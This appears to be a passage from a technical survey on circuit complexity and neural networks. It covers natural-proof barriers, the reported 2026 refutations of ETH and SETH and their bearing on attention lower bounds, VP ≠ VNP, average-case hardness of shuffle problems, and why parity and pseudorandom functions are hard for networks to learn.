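For specific problems in NP, the known bounds are much weaker. In early November 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet proved a bound on circuit size that grows faster than n. On 24 November, OpenAI posted a paper on matrix multiplication that included such a bound for deciding whether all items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed this until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The proof concerns a type of algebraic network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) adds a computer-checked translation from ordinary Boolean circuits. The bound exceeds linear growth only by a power of log n, far short of the growth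 faster than every polynomial needed to place a problem outside P/poly.

### Why proofs are hard to find

Razborov and Rudich explained in 1994 why the methods that work against AC0 do not extend to P/poly. A typical proof against AC0 finds a property that separates complicated functions from simple ones. For example, fixing most of the input bits at random usually makes a function with small AC0 circuits constant or nearly so, but parity still depends on the remaining bits. Razborov and Rudich call a proof "natural" if its property meets three conditions: no function with small circuits has it, a random function has it with reasonable probability, and a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table of values.

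Such a test would also break cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key and a small circuit, but without the key its truth table should look random to any feasible test. A natural property would hold for a good share of random tables and for no pseudorandom one, so it would distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones. If there are pseudorandom functions that resist attacks of nearly exponential length, no natural proof can show that a problem lies outside P/poly. In 1997, Naor and Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0 from standard cryptographic assumptions, so the same limit applies to natural proofs that TC0 ≠ NC1.

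Diagonalisation avoids the barrier because it constructs one function that differs from every small circuit, as the program with the lookup tables does, and random functions need not share any special property with that function. But most diagonal arguments still work if all programs and circuits can get answers to some fixed problem in one step. If that problem is the quantified-formula problem, polynomial time and polynomial memory become equally powerful, so an argument that still works in this setting cannot prove PSPACE ⊄ P/poly. Baker, Gill and Solovay identified this second barrier in 1975.

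Allender and Koucký concluded in 2010 that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow from a proof that majority circuits need, say, N¹·⁰¹ gates at every constant depth to combine N shuffles of five objects. Such a proof looks closer than it is. The small bound would be enough because combining the shuffles in blocks greatly reduces the number of gates. Suppose constant-depth majority circuits could combine N shuffles using N³ gates. A million shuffles would then take 10¹⁸ gates if combined all at once. Cutting the list into blocks of ten and combining each block with 1,000 gates takes 10⁸ gates and leaves 100,000 shuffles. Six such rounds leave a single shuffle, using about 1.1 × 10⁸ gates in total and six times the depth. With larger blocks for longer lists, the number of rounds stays fixed and the size can be as close to linear as one likes.

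These difficulties also apply to real-valued networks. Researchers have proved that small ReLU networks of depth three can approximate some functions that need exponentially many units at depth two. Vardi and Shamir showed in 2020 that comparable results for constant depths beyond four would settle open problems about threshold circuits, which are circuits of majority gates with weighted inputs. Some of those results would also have to overcome the natural-proofs barrier. If each input is rounded to a few bits, a ReLU network with moderate weights can be converted into a threshold circuit, and a shallow threshold circuit for the rounded function can be converted back into a shallow network. A function that shallow networks cannot approximate therefore yields a Boolean function that shallow threshold circuits cannot compute.

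### The exponential time hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some setting of n variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. k-SAT is the same problem with clauses of length k. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c > 0. The strong form (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. This would mean that as k grows, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

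Both are false. In late October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves k-SAT for every fixed k, and even counts the solutions. Lance Fortnow gives its running time in a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula, it is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes ETH. It also refutes SETH, because SETH implies ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had independently found an algorithm on 16 October. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. By the end of November there was also a simpler argument, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

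Both algorithms rewrite the number of solutions as a signed sum of terms and choose a cheap order of evaluation for each term, as Fischer (2026) explains in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*. A small identity shows the kind of rewriting involved:

ab + cd = ad + cb + (a − c)(b − d)

The right-hand side pairs the factors differently, which requires a correction term. When the letters stand for large arrays, the new pairing can take much less computation to evaluate, and the algorithm can treat the correction in the same way.

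The gain appears very slowly. If we ignore the constant in the exponent and take logarithms to base 2, log log n / √log n is 1 for n = 2¹⁶, 0.75 for n = 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶. The constants delay the gain much further. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that its fastest algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any formula that fits into a computer. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he expects no version of it to beat the SAT solvers that engineers use.

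The refutation also implies little about NP as a whole. Rewriting another NP problem as 3-SAT usually adds variables. If a problem of size n becomes a formula with n² variables, an algorithm slightly faster than 2^(n²) does not help, because exhaustive search on the original problem may take only 2ⁿ steps. Fortnow notes that subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, which is much faster than the new bound.

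Earlier in October, before ETH was refuted, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two conjectures about problems that ordinary programs solve quickly. One was that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps. The new algorithm takes about n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps, which saves less than 2% for a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors.

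Two years earlier, Bill Gasarch had drafted an explanation of why people believed such statements, which he published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. People believe P ≠ NP for two reasons. Many have failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and such an algorithm would give one for every problem in NP. The conjectures disproved in October had the first kind of support but nothing as strong as the second.

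PSPACE ⊄ P/poly has both, and it could also survive much larger algorithmic improvements. A slightly better exponent was enough to refute the conjecture about sums of three numbers. Solving the quantified-formula problem in 2^√n steps would be a far greater advance than the new algorithm for k-SAT, yet PSPACE ⊄ P/poly could still be true.

The case for TC0 ≠ NC1 is somewhat weaker. The shuffling problem is NC1-complete, so if constant-depth majority circuits could solve it, TC0 would equal NC1, and a single fixed depth would suffice for every problem in TC0. But constant-depth majority circuits are more capable than people expected. For example, Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that uniform circuits of this kind can divide long integers. The gap between constant and logarithmic depth is also small compared with the gap between polynomial and exponential size.

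### Attention and orthogonal vectors

A refutation of SETH would matter for neural networks because several lower bounds on the running time of attention assume it. Computing the scores for n tokens directly takes about n² steps. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved in 2022 that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can do substantially better, even approximately. In 2023, Alman and Song studied vectors with about log n entries. They showed that an algorithm can approximate attention in nearly linear time if all the entries are well below √log n in size, but that SETH implies quadratic time is necessary once they reach about √log n. Alman and Yu showed in 2024 that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents, but that under SETH or a related conjecture no substantially subquadratic method can. Mamba and other fast replacements for attention would therefore be unable to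 perform this task.

The orthogonal-vectors problem links SAT to attention. Given two lists of N binary vectors, the problem is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have no position where both contain a 1. Williams showed in 2005 how to turn a SAT formula into such lists. For a formula with 40 variables, the first list has one vector for each of the 1,048,576 settings of the first 20 variables, and the second has one for each setting of the last 20. Each vector has one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting of those 20 variables satisfies the clause and 1 if not. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. With n variables, N is 2^(n/2), so an algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N¹·⁹ steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for clauses of any length, which SETH rules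 out.

One attention computation can then solve the orthogonal-vectors problem. The first list supplies the queries and the second supplies the keys, scaled so that each score is −β times the number of positions where both vectors contain a 1. An orthogonal pair scores 0, and any other pair scores at most −β. We add a dummy key that always scores −β/2 and has value 0, and we set the value of every other key to 1. The output for each query is then the share of its attention on the real keys. With 1,000 keys and β = 28, this share is below 0.001 if the query has no orthogonal partner and above 0.999 if it has one. A substantially subquadratic algorithm for attention would therefore give a substantially subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors.

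The refutation of SETH removes the first step of this chain but not the second. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for SAT, but the reverse does not follow, because an arbitrary pair of lists need not come from a short formula. Chukhin reports that the new SAT algorithms give no faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors. The orthogonal-vectors conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that the problem takes more than N^(2−ε) steps for vectors of length c log N. It was still open in November, and *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), which appeared later that month, assumes it. The bounds on attention rely on the hardness of orthogonal vectors, or of nearest-neighbour problems whose hardness derives from it, so they still hold if one assumes the conjecture directly.

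The conjecture has less support than before. SETH implied it, and Fischer refuted another hypothesis that had implied a version for longer vectors. Under that hypothesis, searching a hypergraph (a graph whose edges can each join several points) for a group of k points with all possible edges among them takes essentially nᵏ steps. However, Chukhin proved without any assumption that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need at least N^(2−ε) gates for orthogonal vectors, if the vectors are long enough (a suitable power of log N). This confirms the conjecture for one weak type of algorithm, but it does not yield an unconditional bound for attention algorithms, which can use arithmetic that these circuits cannot perform efficiently.

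A lower bound may still be true after the hypothesis behind its proof is refuted. For many problems whose lower bounds relied on the hypergraph hypothesis, Fischer writes only that the bounds "have now lost their basis" and that faster algorithms may exist. For others, the refutation directly provides a faster algorithm. For example, satisfying as many clauses as possible when each has at most three entries now takes 2^((1−δ)n) steps for some δ > 0. The quadratic lower bounds for attention have only lost their basis. Their proofs from SETH no longer establish anything, but no substantially subquadratic algorithm has appeared in the setting they describe.

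Faster algorithms exist when the vectors have a fixed number of entries d. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give one that takes about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This is nearly linear for d = 2 or 3, and the exponent is 3/2 for d = 6 or 7. For d = 64, a common size for an attention head, the exponent is about 1.94. At n = 2²⁰, that makes the algorithm only 2.3 times faster than a quadratic one, ignoring factors that grow with d and log n. The algorithm doesn't contradict the orthogonal-vectors conjecture, which concerns vectors whose d grows with the logarithm of n. Huang and Chen show that the conjecture still implies a quadratic bound if d grows with n, however slowly.

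### Permanents, random bits and the Boolean classes

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a separation that complexity theorists had sought since the 1970s. It concerns algebraic circuits, which compute polynomials from variables and constants using only addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and algebraic circuits of polynomial size. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over all 0–1 settings of some of their variables, and these sums can have exponentially many terms.

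The standard example compares the determinant of a matrix with its permanent, which has the same terms but no minus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in VNP, and the new proofs show that it is not in VP over the real numbers. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anthropic's bound is that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. This bound eventually outgrows every polynomial, but slowly. If the constant is 1, it passes n³ when n passes 2²⁷, and n¹⁰ only when n passes 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

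This does not separate any Boolean classes, because a Boolean circuit has more freedom. An algebraic circuit must compute the permanent as a polynomial, correct for all numbers. A Boolean circuit only has to output the correct bits for matrices of 0s and 1s, and it can inspect and manipulate the bits of every intermediate result. This freedom can matter a lot. For example, it is easy to compute whether the permanent is odd or even, because changing plus signs to minus signs does not affect parity, so the permanent has the same parity as the determinant, which is easy to compute.

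The Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth O((log n)²) cannot count the solutions of NP problems. Fortnow points out that this is weaker than NP ⊄ P/poly, and that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this. In the other direction, Bürgisser proved in 2000 that a Boolean separation of this type would imply VP ≠ VNP, assuming a generalised Riemann hypothesis. The algebraic result does not cover real-valued neural networks either, because a ReLU unit compares its input with zero, which no circuit of additions and multiplications can do.

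The method of proof may matter more than the result. The proofs end with a diagonalisation, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks lets them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. He lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when ETH was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Fortnow is more reserved and sees no technique in the proofs that can handle Boolean computation in full.

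Another result from the autumn does concern an ordinary class. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that L = RL = BPL among the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October. RL and BPL contain the problems that programs with logarithmic memory can solve in polynomial time with random bits. An RL program may err only when the right answer is "yes", while a BPL program may err either way. The theorem means that random bits don't let such programs solve any more problems.

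The theorem applies to small recurrent networks that sample their chain of thought at random. If an efficient program with logarithmic memory computes the weights for every n, running such a network is a randomised computation with logarithmic memory. So if the network writes polynomially many tokens and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3, the problem is in L, meaning that a program without random bits could also solve it in logarithmic memory. The theorem does not show that L differs from P. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the October results brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

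PSPACE ⊄ P/poly and TC0 ≠ NC1 both remained open after these results. Either would be a Boolean separation of the kind that Fortnow still considered out of reach on 24 November.

| Statement | Status in December 2026 | Results about networks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE ⊄ P/poly | Open | A chain of thought helps constant-size recurrent networks |
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open | One-pass log-precision transformers cannot follow swaps of five objects; log n loops achieve more than log n written tokens; self-conditioning helps flow matching with a TC0 backbone |
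| NP ⊄ P/poly | Open | Next-token models of polynomial size cannot represent some distributions that are easy to score |
| The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | Open | Restricted Boltzmann machines need more than polynomial size for some functions that small deep ones represent |
| P ≠ NP | Open | Some filtered outputs of a next-token model are beyond every polynomial-time next-token model with fixed weights |
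| One-way functions exist | Open | Left-to-right samplers without private memory cannot produce some distributions that are easy to sample in another order |
| Exponential time hypothesis | False, October 2026 | None of the circuit-based separations |
| Strong exponential time hypothesis | False, October 2026 | Quadratic lower bounds for attention, as first proved |
| Orthogonal-vectors conjecture | Open, without its former support from SETH | The same bounds for attention, with this conjecture as the premise |
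| L = RL = BPL | Proved, October 2026 | Random sampling does not take uniform constant-size recurrent networks beyond L |
| VP ≠ VNP | Proved, November 2026 | None |
| Parity is outside AC0 | Proved in the 1980s | Constant-precision transformers need written tokens for parity; self-conditioning helps flow matching with an AC0 backbone |

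## Fixed sizes, typical inputs and learnability

A proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 would show that no log-precision transformer can track five objects through shuffle sequences of every length in one pass. It would not give the length at which a particular model first fails or the share of ordinary inputs on which it fails. It also would not help with problems that a model can solve in principle but may never learn to solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the relation between worst-case theorems and trained models a central challenge for the field.

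### Tables for finite sets of inputs

A large enough network can store the answers to any finite set of questions. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough for a yes-or-no answer to each of the 8.8 × 10¹² possible 43-bit inputs. An input of that length is less than three tokens of text, but the same parameters could instead store answers for selected longer inputs. If each entry consists of a 64-bit fingerprint of the input and a one-bit answer, there is room for about 250 billion questions. Because a benchmark is always a finite list of questions, a perfect score on one cannot contradict a circuit lower bound.

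The same holds for everything a deployed model can read, because it accepts inputs only up to some maximum length. Every problem restricted to those inputs has a constant-depth circuit, although the circuit may be extremely large. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's "ceiling" as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it. To keep lookup tables from making this trivial, it fixes the circuit's depth at d and its size at nˢ before choosing the best circuit. If any polynomial-size family were allowed, then for each length n some family would contain a complete table for that length, and the ceiling would be 100% at every length.

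Class separations describe how the required resources grow with input size, and that growth may start to matter only at sizes nobody will use, as with the new k-SAT algorithm. We need the actual constants to draw conclusions about a particular network.

### How far a given depth goes

Constant depth may be a less severe restriction than it sounds, because log₂ of a million is only about 20 and many language models have more layers than that. Its severity depends on how many extra layers each doubling of the input requires. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates this for two problems that lie outside TC0 under standard conjectures.

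The first is recognising a regular language, which includes the shuffling problem. The transformer combines neighbouring blocks of the input in pairs, as a looped transformer does, and each round takes four layers. An input of n symbols needs at most 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 32-layer model can handle 64 symbols and an 80-layer model can handle 262,144. For a million symbols, 85 layers are enough. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 symbols for the 32- and 80-layer models because it leaves out the rounding. These networks may have different weights for each input length. A version that repeats one block of layers with the same weights needs eight layers per doubling of the input length and nine more at the end, or 169 for a million symbols.

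The second problem is deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. Once the transformer has computed which pairs of nodes are within distance 4 of each other, it can find all pairs within distance 8 by checking for a midpoint within distance 4 of both nodes. Each doubling takes two layers, and the whole construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion.

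For graphs, however, context length becomes the limit before depth does. The construction uses one pause token for every triple of start, midpoint and end nodes, so a graph with n nodes needs n³ tokens. A graph with 128 nodes needs about 2.1 million, and one with 2.1 billion nodes would need about 10²⁸. A context of a million tokens can handle only about 100 nodes, and 32 layers are already enough for a graph of that size.

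### How many bits log precision means

The same constructions require "at least c log n bits" per number, for a constant c that Merrill and Sabharwal do not specify. One can estimate c from how their transformers match positions. As in their earlier simulation of a Turing machine, position i is represented by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), rescaled to length 1. Its attention score is 1 with itself and about 1 − 1/(2i⁴) with the next position.

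At position 1,000, the two scores differ by 5 × 10⁻¹³, so telling them apart takes about 41 binary digits. It takes roughly 4 log₂ n digits at position n, and about 81 at position 2²⁰. In 32-bit floating point, which has 24 significant bits, both scores round to 1 from about position 64 onwards. In 64-bit floating point, this happens from about position 10,000. Other ways of matching positions may need fewer bits, and trained models use other position encodings. But this construction does not show that an 80-layer model running in 16-bit arithmetic could follow 262,144 shuffles.

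Low precision limits what the network can do, but the AC0 bound for constant precision is also asymptotic. A model that processes 100 tokens with 16-bit numbers has more than enough bits to count to 100 in a suitable format, and neither the log-precision nor the constant-precision theorem determines what it can do at that length.

### Rare inputs

A circuit lower bound for a problem means that every small circuit gets at least one input wrong, possibly only one out of 2ⁿ. In the decision version of the shuffling problem, which asks whether every object ends where it began, a network can do well by always answering "no", without tracking the objects. After a long random list with an even number of swaps, the 60 possible arrangements are about equally likely, so "no" is right 98.3% of the time. After an odd number of swaps, "no" is always right.

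Asking for the final arrangement removes this shortcut, but the problem's difficulty still depends on the choice of inputs. He et al. give a distribution under which the problem is easy, although no shallow circuit solves it on all inputs if TC0 ≠ NC1. Suppose that in all but a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of lists, at most three of the n shuffles move anything. A constant-depth circuit can find the first, second and third of these active shuffles by counting how many occur up to each position. It then looks up their combined effect in a table, with an accuracy of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Real inputs may well resemble this, for example a long log file in which only a few entries affect the quantity someone asks about.

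*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar shortcut for graphs. In a random graph with 24 nodes and 24 edges, nodes with many edges are more likely to be connected to others. A transformer can therefore often use the number of edges at two nodes to guess whether a path connects them, without finding the path.

Ruling out high average accuracy requires average-case hardness, which means that every small circuit fails on a substantial share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For many problems this is a further assumption, but for shuffles it follows from worst-case hardness, because one can convert any list of shuffles into a random list whose answer gives the answer for the original.

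Five items have 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps. Any list g₁, g₂, ..., gₙ of these shuffles can be randomized so that its combined result is still recoverable. To do this, we draw independent random shuffles h₀, ..., hₙ from the same 60 and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new list is uniformly random, whatever the original was. When it is carried out, the random shuffles cancel except for h₀⁻¹ at the start and hₙ at the end, and undoing those two gives the original result.

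Suppose a shallow circuit finds the final arrangement for 99% of random lists. Given any list, we disguise it in 3n independent ways, run the circuit on each disguise, undo the end shuffles and take the most common answer. This fails on any one list with probability at most 0.199³ⁿ. There are only 60ⁿ lists, so some fixed choice of disguises works for all of them, as with the random seeds for training, and we can build it into the circuit. The result is still a constant-depth majority circuit of polynomial size, and it solves an NC1-complete problem without error. If TC0 ≠ NC1, such circuits cannot exist for every n, so neither can the 99% circuits.

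He and colleagues refine this argument to cover circuits that do only slightly better than guessing, a result that also follows from work by Miles and Viola in 2013. On uniformly random even shuffles, the accuracy of any shallow circuit is at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ, for every k and all large enough n. This assumes that shallow circuits fail at every large length; the usual conjecture gives the bound only for infinitely many lengths. With all 120 shuffles, a circuit can count the odd ones to learn whether the final arrangement is odd or even. This leaves 60 candidates, so the same bound applies, although 1/60 is now twice the guessing rate.

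Such a ceiling lets us make a prediction about trained models that a worst-case theorem does not. If we replace a model's chain of thought with text that does not depend on that chain, such as dots or a restatement of the question, the model needs only one pass to answer. So its accuracy is at most the ceiling, however it was trained, once n is large enough for the model's depth and size.

Parity is hard on average for AC0, and the proof requires no conjecture. Håstad proved that on random n-bit strings, a circuit of depth d and size S computes parity with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−κn/(log S)^(d−1)), for some constant κ > 0. With n = 2²⁰ and S = n³, log₂ S is 60. If κ were 1, the bound at depth four would be 1/2 + 2⁻⁴·⁹, or about 53%. At depth five it would exceed 100% and so rule nothing out. Translating one transformer layer into gates usually takes more than one level, so even at a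 million bits this bound can restrict only very shallow networks.

Whether worst-case hardness implies hardness on random inputs depends on the complexity class. In 1991, Lipton showed how to disguise the input when computing the permanent of an n × n matrix X modulo a large prime. One picks a random matrix R and computes the permanents of X + R, X + 2R, ..., X + (n + 1)R. Each of these matrices is uniformly random by itself, and the results determine a polynomial of degree n whose value at zero is the permanent of X. Trevisan and Vadhan constructed a PSPACE-complete problem that allows a similar disguise. Therefore, if PSPACE ⊄ P/poly, some PSPACE problem is also hard for small circuits on a noticeable share of random inputs.

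Bogdanov and Trevisan proved in 2006 that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no NP-complete problem can be disguised as random questions in this way, at least if all the questions must be chosen in advance. NP ⊄ P/poly alone therefore isn't known to imply that next-token models of polynomial size fail on typical formulas. The existence of one-way functions is already an average-case assumption, which is why the results of Arnon and colleagues can allow for some error.

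### Enough examples but not enough time

A network may be able to solve a problem on every input of interest and still not learn to do so. The number of examples is rarely what stands in the way. If a finite set ℋ of hypotheses contains the right one, then

m = (1/ε)(ln |ℋ| + ln(1/δ))

random examples are enough. With probability 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. A hypothesis with a higher error rate fits m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, and adding up these probabilities over all of ℋ gives at most δ.

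For instance, about 25,000 bits can describe a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates. With ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives about 1.7 million examples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, concludes that polynomially many examples are enough to learn circuits of any polynomial size. The hard part is finding a circuit that fits the examples, since there are about 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

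Cryptography provides evidence that no shortcut exists in general. Suppose an efficient program could learn pseudorandom functions from random examples, without their secret keys. Given a list of labelled examples, we could train the program on most of them and have it predict the remaining labels. It would be right half the time if the labels were truly random, but noticeably more often if they came from a pseudorandom function. We could then efficiently tell the two apart, which is impossible by the definition of a pseudorandom function. The argument does not depend on the form of the program's hypothesis, so using a larger network than necessary would not help.

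Even constant-depth majority circuits are hard to learn, because Naor and Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0. The survey says this hardness begins at depth five, assuming that it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Linial, Mansour and Nisan gave an algorithm that learns AC0 circuits from uniformly random inputs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Known lower bounds stop at about the point where learning becomes hard, because the natural-proofs barrier relies on the same pseudorandom functions. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves that a typical circuit class contains pseudorandom functions if and only if it is hard to learn.

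A new construction brings the result close to ordinary neural networks. In *Information Loss Is All You Need*, Qian (2026) builds functions that are easy to compute but look random because they discard information by rounding. Each function uses a secret list s of N numbers modulo a prime q. It multiplies its input, a random matrix, by s modulo q to get a list u. In the smallest case, q = 3 and u has three entries. The function then computes u₁ + u₃, u₂ − u₁ + u₃ and u₃ − u₂, divides each by 3, rounds down, and adds the results modulo 3. For example, if u = (2, 1, 2), the three sums are 4, 1 and 1, which become 1, 0 and 0 after division and rounding, so the label is 1.

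Without the rounding, the three sums would add up to 3u₃, and the label would be u₃. Each example would then be a linear equation in the secret, and about N equations would reveal it. After rounding, about N examples still determine the secret in principle, but the only obvious way to find it is to try every possible secret. Qian proves that for suitable larger parameters, predicting the labels is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, which researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

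ReLU networks with two hidden layers and polynomial size can compute these functions. Under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn all such networks, even from error-free, uniformly random examples. However, the hard networks encode a random secret, and the theorem does not rule out that many useful functions of the same size are easy to learn, as the majority function is.

### Parity and gradient descent

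Some functions are hard to learn by gradient descent but easy to learn by other algorithms. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset S of n input bits. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns indicate which bits are in S. For n = 100, slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine S, and Gaussian elimination finds it in a fraction of a second.

Gradient descent uses the examples only through averages. If we write the parity χ_S(x) as +1 or −1, the part of the gradient that depends on S is the average of χ_S(x)g(x), where g depends on the network but not on S. Different parities are uncorrelated, so χ_S(x)χ_T(x) averages to zero whenever S ≠ T. The squares of the averages of χ_S(x)g(x) over all 2ⁿ subsets S therefore add up to the average of g(x)². For a typical subset, the square is only about 2⁻ⁿ times the average of g(x)².

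At n = 30, the signal is about 1/33,000 of the size of g. The random error in an average over B examples is about 1/√B, so detecting the signal takes about a billion examples. At n = 100, it takes about 10³⁰. With fewer examples, the updates are practically the same for every S. Small subsets are easier because there are few of them. For example, 100 bits contain only 4,950 pairs.

The result concerns noisy gradients. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that with precise enough gradients from single examples, a specially designed network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Ordinary networks and training runs are not designed this way.

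Abbe and colleagues propose a measure that applies to a single task instead of a large set like the parities. The "globality degree" of a task is the smallest number of input tokens one must see, besides knowing how often each token occurs, to get information about the answer. The amount of information may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. The parity of all the bits has degree zero because the number of 1s determines it. For the parity of half the bits, the degree grows with n.

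In their main example, the task is to decide whether two given nodes are connected in a graph that is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n nodes. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. The construction with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers shows that transformers of logarithmic depth can express the solution. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the degree stays constant as n grows. They prove that training fails for a version with three cycles.

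They also prove that a chain of thought does not help if training gives no guidance about what to write in it. The expressivity theorems guarantee that a useful chain exists, but a network that has not begun to write one gets no signal about which tokens would help. With worked examples, predicting each token can become a separate, easy task, as in the running parity of a bit string, where each token depends on only two others.

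### Sensitive functions

Transformers struggle with the parity of all the bits. The argument about unknown subsets does not explain this, since there is only one such function and a transformer can count 1s by averaging. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to how accurately the weights must be set.

A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits whose change would flip the answer, averaged over all inputs. For 100 bits, this is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. When a transformer attends evenly to n tokens, changing one token moves the average by only about 1/n, which makes it hard for the output to depend on any single token. The normalisation step can compensate because it divides each vector by the spread of its entries, which greatly magnifies small differences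 when the spread is close to zero. Chiang and Cholak's transformers for parity rely on this effect. Hahn and Rofin prove that if the other weights stay bounded, the average squared magnification must grow roughly like √n in any transformer that computes parity.

A magnification that depends on a nearly zero spread is fragile, because a small change to the weights usually makes the spread larger. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin move all the weights by a total distance ρ in a random direction and compute the average squared change in the output, which they call L(ρ, n). If the outputs are +1 and −1 and the function has average sensitivity s(n), they prove that

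lim (ρ → 0) lim inf (n → ∞) L(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf (n → ∞) s(n)/n − a small term,

where the small term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. For parity, s(n)/n is 1, so the right-hand side is nearly 1. That is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every input and so carries no information about the answer. For majority, s(n)/n tends to zero and the theorem implies nothing.

Any fixed change to the weights, however small, makes the transformer lose much of its accuracy beyond some input length. Good weights for long strings are therefore isolated points that training can easily miss. Even if training finds weights that work up to length 30, a tiny remaining error can ruin the answers at greater lengths. A chain of thought removes this difficulty, because each token of the running parity has bounded sensitivity.

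The theorem does not give the length at which the problem starts. It covers encoders whose vectors have more than 12 entries per layer, a condition that ordinary models easily meet. It describes the good weights but not how training moves through the others, so the inference that training fails because good weights are isolated rests on experience with gradient descent. Within these limits, the theorem explains why training on parity can fail. No class separation can explain this, because parity is in TC0 and a single transformer can compute it at every length.

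### Learning a chain of thought from rewards

Reinforcement learning often rewards a language model only for its final answer and leaves the chain of thought to develop by itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* gives conditions under which this works for a simple task. The input lists the edges of two separate chains of n nodes in arbitrary order, followed by a starting node. The model writes one node after another until it writes the end of either chain, and is rewarded if this is the end of the chain containing the starting node. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can name the right end for every n without first writing other nodes.

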